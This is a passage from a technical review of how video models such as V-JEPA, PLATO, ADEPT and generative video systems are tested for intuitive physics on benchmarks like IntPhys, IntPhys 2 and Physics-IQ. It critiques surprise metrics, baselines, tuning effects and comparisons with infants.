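Their results on the much larger private test set show how much these choices change the measured error rate of the same network on the same videos. For object permanence, V-JEPA's error rate on pairs was 0.28% using average surprise and 4.4% using maximum surprise. On single videos, it was 38.3% using the average and 19.2% using the maximum. A robot watching a live camera faces the harder single-video task, because it has no matched video for comparison.

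A tiny gap in surprise between possible and impossible videos is fine if it is consistent, but often it isn't. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, plotted surprise frame by frame for several V-JEPA models on IntPhys 2, a photorealistic successor to IntPhys. In the pairs they show, the curves for the possible and impossible videos rise and fall together and nearly coincide. They conclude that accuracy based on average surprise is "highly sensitive to noise". They base this on a few examples, but it fits the models' near-chance overall accuracy on the benchmark.

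### Denoising loss

Most generative video models have no separate prediction of the future to compare with what happened. They do have a denoising loss. The tester adds known noise ε to a finished clip, runs the network and measures how badly it recovers that noise:

L(x) = average of ‖ ε − ε̂ ‖² over several noise levels

Here x is the clip and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. Up to a constant, this loss is an upper bound on −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the clip. A low loss therefore suggests that the model assigns the clip a high probability, but doesn't prove it, because the bound may be tighter for one clip than for another.

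*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. It uses a simulator to render 12 kinds of scene, such as colliding balls, draped cloth and moving shadows, in physically valid and invalid versions with the same camera, lighting and textures. The test adds the same noise to both videos in a pair, at ten levels. The error rate is the share of pairs in which the valid video does not get the lower loss.

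People also rated the physics in clips that the 12 tested models had generated. Their ranking of the models agreed moderately with the ranking by denoising loss (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean the same order). The error rate had almost no correlation with the aesthetic quality of the models' videos. These results are encouraging, but 12 models is a small sample.

For cloth waving in the wind, six of the 12 models had a lower loss on the impossible video in more than 80% of pairs. A model with no knowledge of cloth should have an error rate of about 50%, so something other than physics must be driving the loss. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible events may sometimes be visually simpler. In one of their invalid versions, parts of the cloth suddenly freeze, and a frozen cloth is presumably easier to denoise than a fluttering one. A similar bias in another scene could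 push the error rate well below 50%, which would look like knowledge of physics.

*YoCausal* (2026) plays clips backwards instead of simulating violations, and counts how often the reversed version has the higher loss. The two versions are well matched because they contain the same frames, but many events also look possible in reverse. Both methods require the network's noise estimates, which companies with closed models don't provide.

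### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models answer in text, so Garrido and colleagues showed each model both videos in random order, told it that exactly one broke the laws of physics, and asked which. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, for example by answering that both videos were plausible, and they counted these as errors. A model that declined this often and guessed in the remaining cases would score 42 to 45%, so 50% is slightly too high a baseline. They could also read the answer probabilities of Qwen2-VL, an open model, and these were often close to 50:50.

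In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) asked models about one video at a time and found that the details of the question could change the result considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked for "yes" or "no" than for 1 or 0, and Qwen2.5-VL couldn't follow the instruction to answer with a digit. Most models did worse with more frames. Bordes and colleagues also rendered some scenes three times with differences that people would hardly notice, such as slightly different clouds, and these could affect the answers.

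Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. But the method can't show whether a model that answers wrongly missed the event, misunderstood the question or didn't know the physics. A right answer doesn't show that the model predicted anything either, since it may have put the clip into words and applied what it learned from text.

### What an untrained network scores

A simple check on any surprise score is to run the test on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and should score 50%. Garrido and colleagues tested 20 untrained copies of V-JEPA, which averaged 51 to 52% on IntPhys. On GRASP, a simulated benchmark that covers more physical properties, the copies averaged 58% for support and 54 to 55% for permanence, continuity, gravity and inertia.

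A random encoder can beat chance on GRASP, probably because the benchmark was designed for judging single videos and its pairs are not well matched. Even a random encoder turns different pixels into different numbers, so its error can depend on how much of the picture changes. If the impossible videos tend to contain more change, it will beat chance.

The gravity and solidity tests in InfLevel-lab, a benchmark of real footage, begin with a clip showing, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA's memory is too short to carry that information into the test, so Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom. V-JEPA's accuracy rose significantly, but so did that of the untrained networks. Under the new labels, the possible video shows an object dropping into a cup, after which nothing more happens. In the impossible video, the object falls through and bounces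 on the table, which is harder to predict regardless of what a model knows about cups.

Scores should therefore be compared with those of untrained networks rather than with chance (50%). V-JEPA's 98% on support in GRASP is impressive against either baseline, but its 62% on inertia looks much weaker next to an untrained network's 54%. Even this comparison may overstate what the model has learned, because training could make a network better at exploiting a flaw in the pairs without teaching it any physics.

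### Choosing the settings after seeing the score

The formula for S(t) does not fix the frame rate, the length of the window or the number of context frames C. Garrido and colleagues considered three frame rates, two window lengths and five context lengths, and for each physical property they reported the context length that gave the best accuracy. They applied the same rule to the other models. They argue that most of the benchmarks lack a separate set of videos for tuning, and that the best setting shows whether a model has the necessary information at all.

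Picking the best of several scores inflates the result. Suppose a model guesses on 60 pairs. Its accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

The best of five independent attempts would average about 57.5%. Scores at different context lengths are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but a reported 57% may still be due to chance.

V-JEPA's accuracy dropped only slightly when the researchers used the same two-frame context for every property and benchmark, so tuning doesn't explain its high scores. Tuning matters more for scores near chance, which are common on IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues ran most models on that benchmark about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run for each group of videos. They ran the models only once on the held-out videos, which resemble the hardest public ones, with settings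 chosen beforehand. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 each scored about three percentage points lower on the held-out videos than on the hard public ones. One would expect a drop of about that size from tuning, but with 344 held-out videos it could also be chance.

Infants offer a useful standard here, as Garrido and colleagues acknowledge. Experimenters don't tell infants which property they are testing or adjust the infants' memory to suit it.

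### Where the error occurs

The average and the maximum both treat all parts of the picture alike, so a model could get a pair right because of a flicker in the background, without distinguishing the two videos at the place where the ball went through the wall. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) tested this by measuring surprise only where and when the violation is visible.

They find the earliest frame at which the relevant object looks different in the two videos. From that frame on, they mark the region where the object's outlines differ and count any of V-JEPA's small video blocks that overlap it as part of the violation. The local score is the prediction error in those blocks for the impossible video minus the error in the same blocks for the possible one. The global score is the same subtraction over the whole picture. Either score counts as correct if it is positive.

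The full breakdown comes from a small V-JEPA that Xu and Cai trained themselves on BabyView, a collection of recordings from cameras on the heads of infants and young children. They tested a copy saved at step 10,000 of 83,250, so early in training, on 150 pairs from a dataset called Physical Concepts:

| | Right globally | Wrong globally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right locally | 47 | 24 | 71 |
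| Wrong locally | 19 | 60 | 79 |
| Total | 66 | 84 | 150 |

Global accuracy was therefore 66/150 = 44.0%, and local accuracy was 71/150 = 47.3%. The two scores disagreed on 24 + 19 = 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In one of these, the local score was clearly positive (0.069), but errors elsewhere lowered the global score to −0.017. In another, the local score was negative (−0.032) but the global score was barely positive (0.0007), so the usual method would have wrongly credited the model with detecting the violation.

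Of the 66 pairs that the global score counted as correct, 19 (29%) had no support at the location of the violation. This share can't be assumed to hold for better models. With 150 pairs, chance alone moves accuracy by about four percentage points, so this half-trained network was probably close to guessing, and correct results from guessing will often lack such support.

The results for larger models are mixed. Xu and Cai tested versions of Meta's V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 with over 600 million parameters, about seven times the size of their own encoder. V-JEPA's accuracy on continuity was about 68% globally and 73% locally, so its errors seem to be higher where the violation is. Both large models also stayed fairly accurate locally on whether objects keep their features. A small model that Su and colleagues had trained on other infant recordings fell from about 80% globally to 54% locally on continuity.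 All four models scored below 50% by both measures on whether objects keep their direction of motion.

Agreement between the two scores doesn't show that a model understands either. In the BabyView model, agreement was about 89% before any training, fell to 59% at step 12,000 and returned to 89% by the end, when accuracy on Physical Concepts was still around 50%. In much of that agreement, both scores must have been wrong.

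The local score also has a weakness. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had higher errors in the marked region for the *possible* video. Xu and Cai suggest, without having tested it, that this region contained a moving object in the possible video and none in the impossible one. A moving object is harder to predict than an empty floor. Measuring only the marked region removes distractions elsewhere, but it makes this imbalance worse because the region is by definition where the two videos differ.

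### Does the error follow the physics?

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested the measure most directly. The test used rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopping at platform height or continuing to fall. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only with the opening. If V-JEPA 2's prediction error measured physical surprise, it should be higher for falling when there is a platform and higher for stopping when there is an opening.

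Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both settings, the opening and the platform. Researchers who tested only the opening would have concluded that the model understands support, and those who tested only the platform would have found that it did worse than guessing.

This is also a counterexample to any general rule that more motion produces more error, since the stopped ball moves less. In a separate experiment with a smaller V-JEPA 2, Hristov and colleagues replaced ordinary clips with a single frame repeated throughout, and the average error went up. The encoder in that experiment received the frames that were supposed to be predicted, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. Still, more motion can apparently raise or lower the error, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

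The falling-ball result doesn't overturn V-JEPA's success on IntPhys. The sets of four in IntPhys cancel out a preference for one kind of ending, as the arithmetic above shows, so a model with only that preference would have scored 50%. The falling-ball test also used a different model and a different principle, and it required predicting 36 frames from 12. But the result does show that success on one set of well-matched pairs doesn't justify treating prediction error as physical surprise elsewhere.

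Changes of appearance can also make the measure misleading. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a small action-conditioned latent predictor, tests the model on videos in which an object jumps to a random place and, as a control, on videos in which the object only changes colour. The model's surprise was consistently higher for the jumps than for undisturbed videos. But when Hristov and colleagues tested this model and two other action-conditioned ones, colour changes also raised the error, although nothing physical had changed. In ordinary V-JEPA 2, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

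Some of these biases cancel in a well-matched pair. Detecting impossible events without such a pair requires a fixed threshold, which Hristov and colleagues also tried. They chose the threshold on 24 separate versions of the falling-ball scene and applied it to the other 256. Accuracy was 81% over the opening, 27% on the platform and 54% overall. The detector wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform and stayed there.

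## Which video models notice impossible events, and what did they learn from?

The first models to do well on infant-style tests had objects built into them by their designers, so they didn't have to discover them. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes ADEPT, a program with two parts. The first is a neural network that divides each frame into objects and estimates the position, speed, rotation and size of each. It deliberately simplifies their shapes, treating screens as thin slabs and everything else as an ellipsoid. The second is a physics engine, like those used in video games, that predicts where the objects will go next.

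A hidden object could be in several places, so ADEPT runs many simulated copies of the scene, called particles. Each particle m has a weight w(m), which rises if the particle fits the latest frame and falls if it doesn't. The surprise score at time t is

surprise(t) = −log [ Σ w(m) · p(o(t) | s(m)) ]

where s(m) is the state of the scene in particle m and o(t) is the set of objects detected in the frame. A video's score is its highest value at any moment.

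Suppose a cube goes behind a screen. In most particles the cube stays there, but in a few ADEPT randomly changes an object's velocity or whether it exists. Smith and colleagues added this step because otherwise almost no particle would fit an impossible event, and the program could lose track of the scene. If the particles without a cube carry 1% of the weight, the surprise when the screen drops is about −ln 0.99 = 0.01 if the cube is there and about −ln 0.01 = 4.6 if it is gone.

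Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight scenarios adapted from infant experiments, including Baillargeon's rotating screen. The training videos showed a few kinds of object moving without colliding, and all the test objects were new. ADEPT distinguished impossible videos from their controls better than chance in all eight scenarios, about as well as adults did. None of the comparison networks, which didn't represent objects explicitly, beat chance in all eight. But ADEPT had learned only to find objects in pictures, and its physics engine supplied the assumptions that objects persist and are solid.

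*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, a model that has no physics engine and so had to learn from video how objects move and interact. PLATO receives each frame together with masks that mark which pixels belong to which object. One network compresses each object into 16 numbers, and a second predicts those numbers for the next frame from the object's past and from the other objects.

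To test it, Piloto and colleagues built the Physical Concepts dataset, with 5,000 sets of four videos for each of five principles: continuity, persistence, solidity, "unchangeableness" (objects keep properties such as their shape) and directional inertia. They made the impossible videos by taking two possible ones that share a frame and swapping what comes after it. The possible and impossible videos therefore contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a network has to use information from further back than the previous frame to tell them apart.

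PLATO did well on all five principles after training on the equivalent of 28 hours of video. It also did well, without further training, on a test set from other researchers. Two similar models that compressed the whole scene into a single code did no better than chance. One of them used 128 numbers to represent the scene, as many as PLATO uses for eight objects, and its predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain its failure.

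This is good evidence that dividing a scene into objects makes physics easier to learn. It is weaker evidence about learning from raw video, because the masks also matched each object from one frame to the next. An infant watching a ball pass behind a screen has to work out without that help that the same ball comes out.

### V-JEPA on three benchmarks

V-JEPA uses neither object masks nor a physics engine. Garrido and colleagues tested their largest version on pairs of videos from three benchmarks. It scored 98% on the public part of IntPhys (about 360 simple simulated videos), 66% on GRASP (about 4,000 simulated videos covering ten properties), and 62% on InfLevel-lab (about 4,000 videos of real objects covering three properties).

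The other models, VideoMAEv2 and the vision-language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 learns by filling in hidden blocks of video, as V-JEPA does, but it predicts their pixels.

The averages hide large differences between properties. Garrido and colleagues examined these differences by training a smaller V-JEPA five times, from different random starting points, and comparing the trained models with 20 untrained copies. The table gives average accuracy on pairs.

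| Benchmark | Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Constancy of shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| GRASP | Constancy of colour, solidity, collision | no significant gain | |
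| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| InfLevel-lab | Gravity, solidity | no significant gain | |

V-JEPA was best at detecting when an object vanished, changed shape or stayed up without support. It was worst at detecting impossible interactions between two objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the model may sample frames too coarsely to catch them. A system may also need to handle objects to learn how they interact. V-JEPA's failures on InfLevel-lab are probably due only to its short memory.

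Even where V-JEPA succeeds, it probably didn't learn the way infants do, because infants learn in a different order. They react to violations of solidity at about two and a half months, before they react to violations of support, such as a box left hanging in mid-air. V-JEPA was nearly perfect on support but showed no significant gain on solidity. Its failure on colour is more like an infant's, since infants don't notice a change of colour behind a screen until they are nearly one.

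The five training runs differed only in their random starting point, yet their scores on IntPhys permanence had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two models, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The GRASP result may not be robust either. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which uses physical time series to improve video models, reports that the original V-JEPA scored only 50.7% on 2,048 GRASP pairs. A score on that many pairs varies by about one point by chance, so this is no better than guessing. Further training on video raised the score to 55.6%, and the paper's own method raised it to 57.8%. The test used two frames of context for every property, but Garrido and colleagues had found that this lowered V-JEPA's score only slightly. The two teams may have used different frame rates, features or versions of the network. I would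 treat the 66% as provisional until someone runs both procedures side by side.

### Did V-JEPA match people?

Garrido and colleagues also submitted V-JEPA to the private IntPhys test, which has 3,600 videos per property, and compared it with people whom Riochet and colleagues had recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. On pairs of videos, people's error rates were 12.5% for permanence, 14.5% for shape and 30% for continuity, while V-JEPA's, based on average surprise, were all below 0.3%. On single videos, V-JEPA's error rates, based on maximum surprise, were 19% for permanence, 22% for shape and 30% for continuity, compared with 24%, 26% and 38% for people.

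The comparison is less impressive for events that happen out of sight, which matter most in a permanence test. On single videos with the violation hidden behind a screen, V-JEPA's error rate was 28% for permanence and 44% for continuity, compared with 50% for guessing. People did no better, at 30% and 47%. But adults surely know that objects don't vanish behind screens, so their errors probably reflect inattention or confusing videos. V-JEPA did well on this test by matching them, but that is little evidence that it understands hidden objects as well as an adult does.

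### What the training had to contain

Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA many times, changing the videos, the size of the network or the way of hiding blocks.

The choice of training videos mattered most. V-JEPA did best when trained on HowTo100M, about 15 years of tutorial videos on subjects such as cooking. It scored above chance when trained on Kinetics-710, clips of activities such as kayaking, but almost at chance when trained on Something-Something-v2, which shows people doing things to objects, such as throwing or uncovering them. The last result is odd, because Something-Something-v2 looks like the most relevant of the three.

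Lack of data can't be the whole explanation, since V-JEPA scored over 70% on every IntPhys property after training on just 128 hours of HowTo100M. Something-Something-v2 has about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, which probably comes to more than 128 hours. Its clips may be too short or too alike. V-JEPA also did worse when Garrido and colleagues trained it on only the middle 2% of every HowTo100M tutorial than when they used a sample of whole videos, which suggests that longer footage of each scene helps more than a larger number of scenes.

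The 128 hours include only unique video. Each training run processed about 263,000 hours (30 years) of footage, so the network went through the small collection roughly 2,000 times. The result shows that a small variety of scenes can be enough, but not that V-JEPA learns quickly.

Model size mattered less, and a network with 115 million parameters still scored over 85% on IntPhys. The method of hiding parts of the video during training also made little difference. Hiding random patches lowered V-JEPA's video classification score by about 20 points, but its IntPhys score by only about five. Always hiding the last quarter of the clip, which trained the network to predict the future, made the results slightly worse.

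Garrido and colleagues conclude that the key is predicting in an abstract representation space. Their experiments support this less well than they support the other findings, because every retrained network predicted representations. The evidence against predicting pixels comes from VideoMAEv2, which was also trained on different data. Moreover, Cosmos-4B, an NVIDIA video generation model, later scored 85% on IntPhys. It predicts the compressed code from which a decoder redraws the frames, so Bordes and colleagues class it as a pixel predictor. V-JEPA's training method clearly works on IntPhys, but it isn't the only one that does.

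### IntPhys 2

Bordes and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the V-JEPA study, built IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had nearly solved the original. It has 1,416 photorealistic videos that test permanence, solidity, continuity and "immutability" (objects keep their shape and structure). As in IntPhys, the videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or carries straight on. In every test, something goes out of view, either behind an obstacle or because the camera turns away, and it generally stays hidden longer than in earlier benchmarks.

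The table shows accuracy in per cent. Bordes and colleagues did not publish the answers for the held-out videos.

| | Type | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | latent predictor | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | latent predictor | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | generative model | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | pixel predictor | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
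| Gemini 2.5 Flash | vision-language model | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | vision-language model | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The human score is the majority vote of three people, who rated each video's plausibility from 1 to 4 without seeing the video it was matched with. The video predictors had an easier task, comparing the two matched videos, but still did little better than guessing. V-JEPA 2 did worse than its predecessor on the old test and only slightly better on the new one, so more training video does not reliably raise these scores.

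The higher scores on some parts of the benchmark may be partly luck, because picking the best run for each small group of videos tends to produce a few high scores. V-JEPA 2, for example, scored 75% on continuity with a moving camera but only 58% with a fixed camera, which ought to be easier.

Bordes and colleagues think the demands on memory are a major reason for the collapse. If an object stays hidden for several seconds, V-JEPA either loses the frames in which it was visible or has to skip frames, which makes the motion jerky. This is plausible, but the failure still largely counts against V-JEPA as a world model, because a hidden object is part of the state that a world model has to hold. The result doesn't show whether V-JEPA would make the right prediction if it had enough memory to retain the object.

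Researchers later tested whether the networks encode the difference between possible and impossible videos even when the surprise score misses it. In November 2026, Hristov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the networks' representations to separate the two kinds of video, then tested them on new scenes. Accuracy was 57.9% for V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% for VideoMAEv2, compared with 50.0% for a classifier given only colour statistics and differences between frames. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reported accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% across the four principles, using similar classifiers. Video generators did about as well as V-JEPA 2 and the other encoders.

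*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports higher scores, including 78% for V-JEPA 2 and 76% for VideoMAE, when the classifier could combine information across time. These scores are on a different scale, since the V-JEPA 2 classifier scored only about 18% from a single frame, far below the 50% that guessing between two videos would give. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests there were only 51 test cases, so the gap between 78% and 76% would be a single case. The classifiers seem to extract information that prediction error misses, but they were trained on labelled examples, which infants don't get and V-JEPA's surprise score doesn't use.

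### Generative models

The broadest comparison of generative models is the denoising test by Yuan and colleagues, which counts how often a model has a lower loss on the impossible video than on the possible one. The best of their 12 models, Hunyuan, had an average error rate of 43.6%, and the worst, AnimateDiff, had 60.8%. Seven of the 12 were below 50%. The table shows why these averages can mislead.

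| Error rate (%) | Average of 12 scenes | Pendulum | Falling droplet | River | Waving cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 43.6 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 68.0 | 77.1 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 43.8 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 64.0 | 34.3 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 68.0 | 22.9 |
| ModelScope | 52.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 40.0 | 84.3 |
| AnimateDiff | 60.8 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 44.0 | 78.6 |

Wan 2.1's average error rate of 44% is slightly better than guessing, but its results varied widely between scenarios. It was wrong about the pendulum and the droplet in fewer than 20% of pairs, and about the river in 64%. The biases that distort the waving-cloth scores may therefore also affect many of the other scores, including the good ones.

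Yuan and colleagues find that error generally falls as models get larger and process more frames. The larger Wan model had an error of 43.8%, compared with 48.0% for the smaller one. But the 5-billion-parameter CogVideoX did slightly worse than the 2-billion one, and four newer models did much worse on the river than the older ones. Models did best on shadows and worst on fluids. Yuan and colleagues suggest that ordinary pictures contain plenty of information about light and geometry, whereas conserving mass or momentum requires coordinating the whole clip.

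On the public IntPhys videos, the same method gave Hunyuan an error rate of 30.5% and the other eight models error rates between 43.6% and 51.1%. V-JEPA's error rate on these videos was about 2%, but it was measured by predicting the future, while the denoising loss covers the whole clip at once. Part of the gap may be due to this difference in measure, since Cosmos-4B reached 85% accuracy on the same benchmark in a predictive test.

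### Do basic expectations have to be innate?

According to the core-knowledge view, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke helped develop, humans have a few specialised systems for reasoning about objects, space, number and other agents. Supporters think these systems evolved long ago and are either innate or present very early in life. They point out that infants react to some impossible events at two and a half months, and that researchers have found similar abilities in apes, crows and chicks. They also argue that what infants see is too noisy for them to learn the principles behind this reasoning from it.

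ADEPT, which Spelke co-authored, comes close to implementing the core knowledge view as a computer model. PLATO is a compromise, because it is given the objects but learns how they behave. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA acquired intuitive physics without either model's built-in knowledge, so a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to do so.

V-JEPA's success on IntPhys supports the claim that general-purpose learning can produce such expectations, at least for simple scenes. But it is weak evidence about how infants acquire them. Evolution could have built in something that a network can also learn, just as foals can walk within hours of birth even though engineers can train a robot to walk from scratch. V-JEPA also learned from videos that adults had filmed to show clearly what they were doing, and even in the 128-hour experiment it saw each video about 2,000 times. Its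 poor results on IntPhys 2 weaken the claim about general-purpose learning, because they suggest that V-JEPA learned much less than people know.

The two sides may also mean different things by "innate". Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) distinguish innate learning machinery from innate content in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Every learner has some innate machinery, and V-JEPA's includes its architecture, its way of masking blocks of video and its slowly changing target encoder. The disagreement is over whether infants also start with content, such as the expectation that hidden objects persist.

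### Learning from a child's point of view

A fairer test of whether infants could learn these expectations would train a model on the kind of video that infants see. Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A VideoMAE trained on the same video scored 53%, the V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 3,000 times as much video as SAYCam, scored 52%.

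Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need data on actions and movement. They could be right, but this experiment is weak evidence. Every model scored close to 50%, so the test was too hard to show whether one kind of video is better than another. IntPhys would have been more informative, since the 128-hour tutorial model does well on it.

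The two models also received very different amounts of training. Xu and Cai calculated from the record stored with the SAYCam model that it had processed about 260 hours of video, less than one full pass through the recordings. The tutorial model had processed about 1,000 times as much. So even if the SAYCam model had done clearly worse, we couldn't have concluded that the child's point of view was the reason.

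Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger collection of about 868 hours from 34 children. When they measured surprise only at the time or place of the violation, accuracy on IntPhys rose from about 50% before training to the mid-50s after. On Physical Concepts, it stayed near 50%. This model had processed about 1,500 hours of video, still less than 1% of what the tutorial model had. It is unclear whether V-JEPA can't learn physics from children's recordings or needs many more passes through them.

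Aw and colleagues got much better results from BabyView with a different design. Their model, BabyZWM, receives one complete frame and a random 10% of the patches from a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and fills in the rest of the second frame. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the few visible patches in the second mainly show what has moved. When the researchers hid patches equally in both frames, the model did substantially worse on several visual tasks.

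The physics test shows a hand interacting with one or two objects. It checks whether the model predicts that an object moves as a whole, that stacked objects move together, and that pushing or separating objects has the right effect. The model receives the first frame and a few patches showing where the hand ends up, then predicts the rest of the second frame. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is. BabyZWM and the standard V-JEPA 2 scored close to 100% in most categories, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not. A version of BabyZWM trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well as the full version, even when it was trained on them only once and roughly in order of the child's age.

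This result shows that a few hundred hours of a child's visual experience contain enough information to learn some simple physics, and that the learning method makes a large difference. It is evidence against any strong version of the claim that children's visual input is too poor to learn from. However, the test is much easier than IntPhys 2. It covers less than half a second, the model is given the hand's final position, and its prediction only has to be better than assuming that nothing moved. The test doesn't measure object permanence, because the model sees only two frames.

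Aw and colleagues suggest that children may be born with a learning method and a few fixed procedures for using what it has learned, while the content comes from experience. They call this position "architectural nativism". One such procedure finds objects by simulating the movement of a small patch and checking which other pixels the model predicts will move with it. The procedure is compact and needs no labelled examples, but it assumes that the parts of an object move together, which is one of the principles that supporters of core knowledge consider innate. The physics test doesn't use this procedure, so it provides cleaner evidence for learning.

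Head-camera recordings also differ from a child's experience in ways that could help or hinder a model trained on them. SAYCam recorded each child for about two hours a week, roughly 3% of the child's waking time if we assume ten waking hours a day. A head camera doesn't record exactly where the child is looking, what an object feels like or what the child was trying to do. Children also choose much of what they see, for instance by dropping a toy again to watch it fall, whereas a network receives the results of someone else's choices. A model may therefore fail because this information is missing, while success shows only that the recordings contained enough for that model, which may learn very differently from a child.

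The children's ages further limit the conclusions. SAYCam starts at six months and BabyView at about five, but infants already react to violations of continuity and solidity at two and a half months, so the recordings can't show what infants had seen before they first had these expectations. The recordings may also make learning easier for a model than it was for the infants, because a six-month-old who already expects objects to persist will look at them, reach for them and follow them in ways that produce more useful video.

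## Do generated videos obey physical laws?

A surprise score measures a network's reaction to an outcome it is given. Generative video models also allow a harder test, in which the network receives the start of a scene and generates the rest. This tests the second of the four claims, that a model predicts outcomes quantitatively. The test covers only the finished video, and a network that has learned the relevant law could still produce a wrong one.

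Researchers have three ways to check whether a generated video obeys physical laws. A person or a vision-language model can watch the video and judge whether it is physically plausible. Researchers can also film the same event and compare the generated video with the recording. Finally, they can measure quantities in the generated video, such as distances and times, and test whether the measurements fit a law.

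The checks fail in different ways. If a generated ball falls at a constant speed instead of speeding up, measuring its acceleration will catch the mistake, but a judge may easily overlook it. If the ball hits an edge and bounces left, when the filmed ball bounced right, a judge will accept the video, but a comparison with the filmed video will count it as wrong, even though both outcomes are possible. If the ball turns from red to blue on the way down, a judge will notice at once, but measuring its acceleration won't reveal the change.

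Vision-language models are especially weak at judging physics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about objects but only 64.6% of questions about physical behaviour. People can at least judge physics separately from realism. In *PhysLoop* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), people rated videos without knowing which system had made them. Plain renderings from a physics simulator averaged 3.94 for physics and 2.59 for realism, while clips from the video generator MiniMax H3 averaged 3.63 for physics and 4.27 for realism.

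### Comparison with real recordings

The best-known benchmark that compares generated videos with real recordings is Physics-IQ, introduced by Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 small experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets. They ran each experiment twice and recorded each run for eight seconds with three fixed cameras, which gave 396 videos. Some experiments have an unusual twist, so that a model can't succeed by reproducing a familiar sequence. In one, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes stops the chain.

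The model has to generate the last five seconds of a video. Some models receive the first three seconds, and others receive only the last frame of those three seconds. Most also get a text description that doesn't reveal the outcome. In a domino scene, the last frame the model receives shows the first domino tipping but not yet touching the second.

A program then marks every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next as moving, and compares the movement in the two videos:

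overlap = area that moves in both videos ÷ area that moves in either

Physics-IQ measures this overlap in three ways. Spatial overlap compares where anything moved, ignoring when. Spatiotemporal overlap compares the videos frame by frame, so the movement must also happen at the right moment. Weighted spatial overlap also considers how much movement occurred at each place, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. A fourth measure, the mean squared error, compares pixel colours directly.

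Even two real recordings of the same experiment differ, because of tiny differences in friction or in how an object is released. Between the two takes, the three overlaps averaged 0.678, 0.535 and 0.577. Motamed and colleagues treat these values as the ceiling and divide each model's overlaps by them. They then average the three results and subtract the model's extra pixel error. For Runway's Gen 3 model, this gives

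(0.201/0.678 + 0.115/0.535 + 0.116/0.577) ÷ 3 − (0.015 − 0.002) ≈ 0.22

or 22 out of 100, close to the published score of 22.8. The best of the eight systems tested was Google's VideoPoet, with 29.5 when it received the three-second clip. OpenAI's first Sora model came last with 10.0. In a separate study, people compared generated clips with real ones and judged the generated clip more plausible in only 3 of 200 comparisons.

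Motamed and colleagues also measured realism, by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asking which was generated. Gemini had the most trouble with Sora's videos, answering correctly 55.6% of the time, although Sora had the lowest physics score. Across the eight systems, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46 and not statistically significant (p = 0.249). Motamed and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated.

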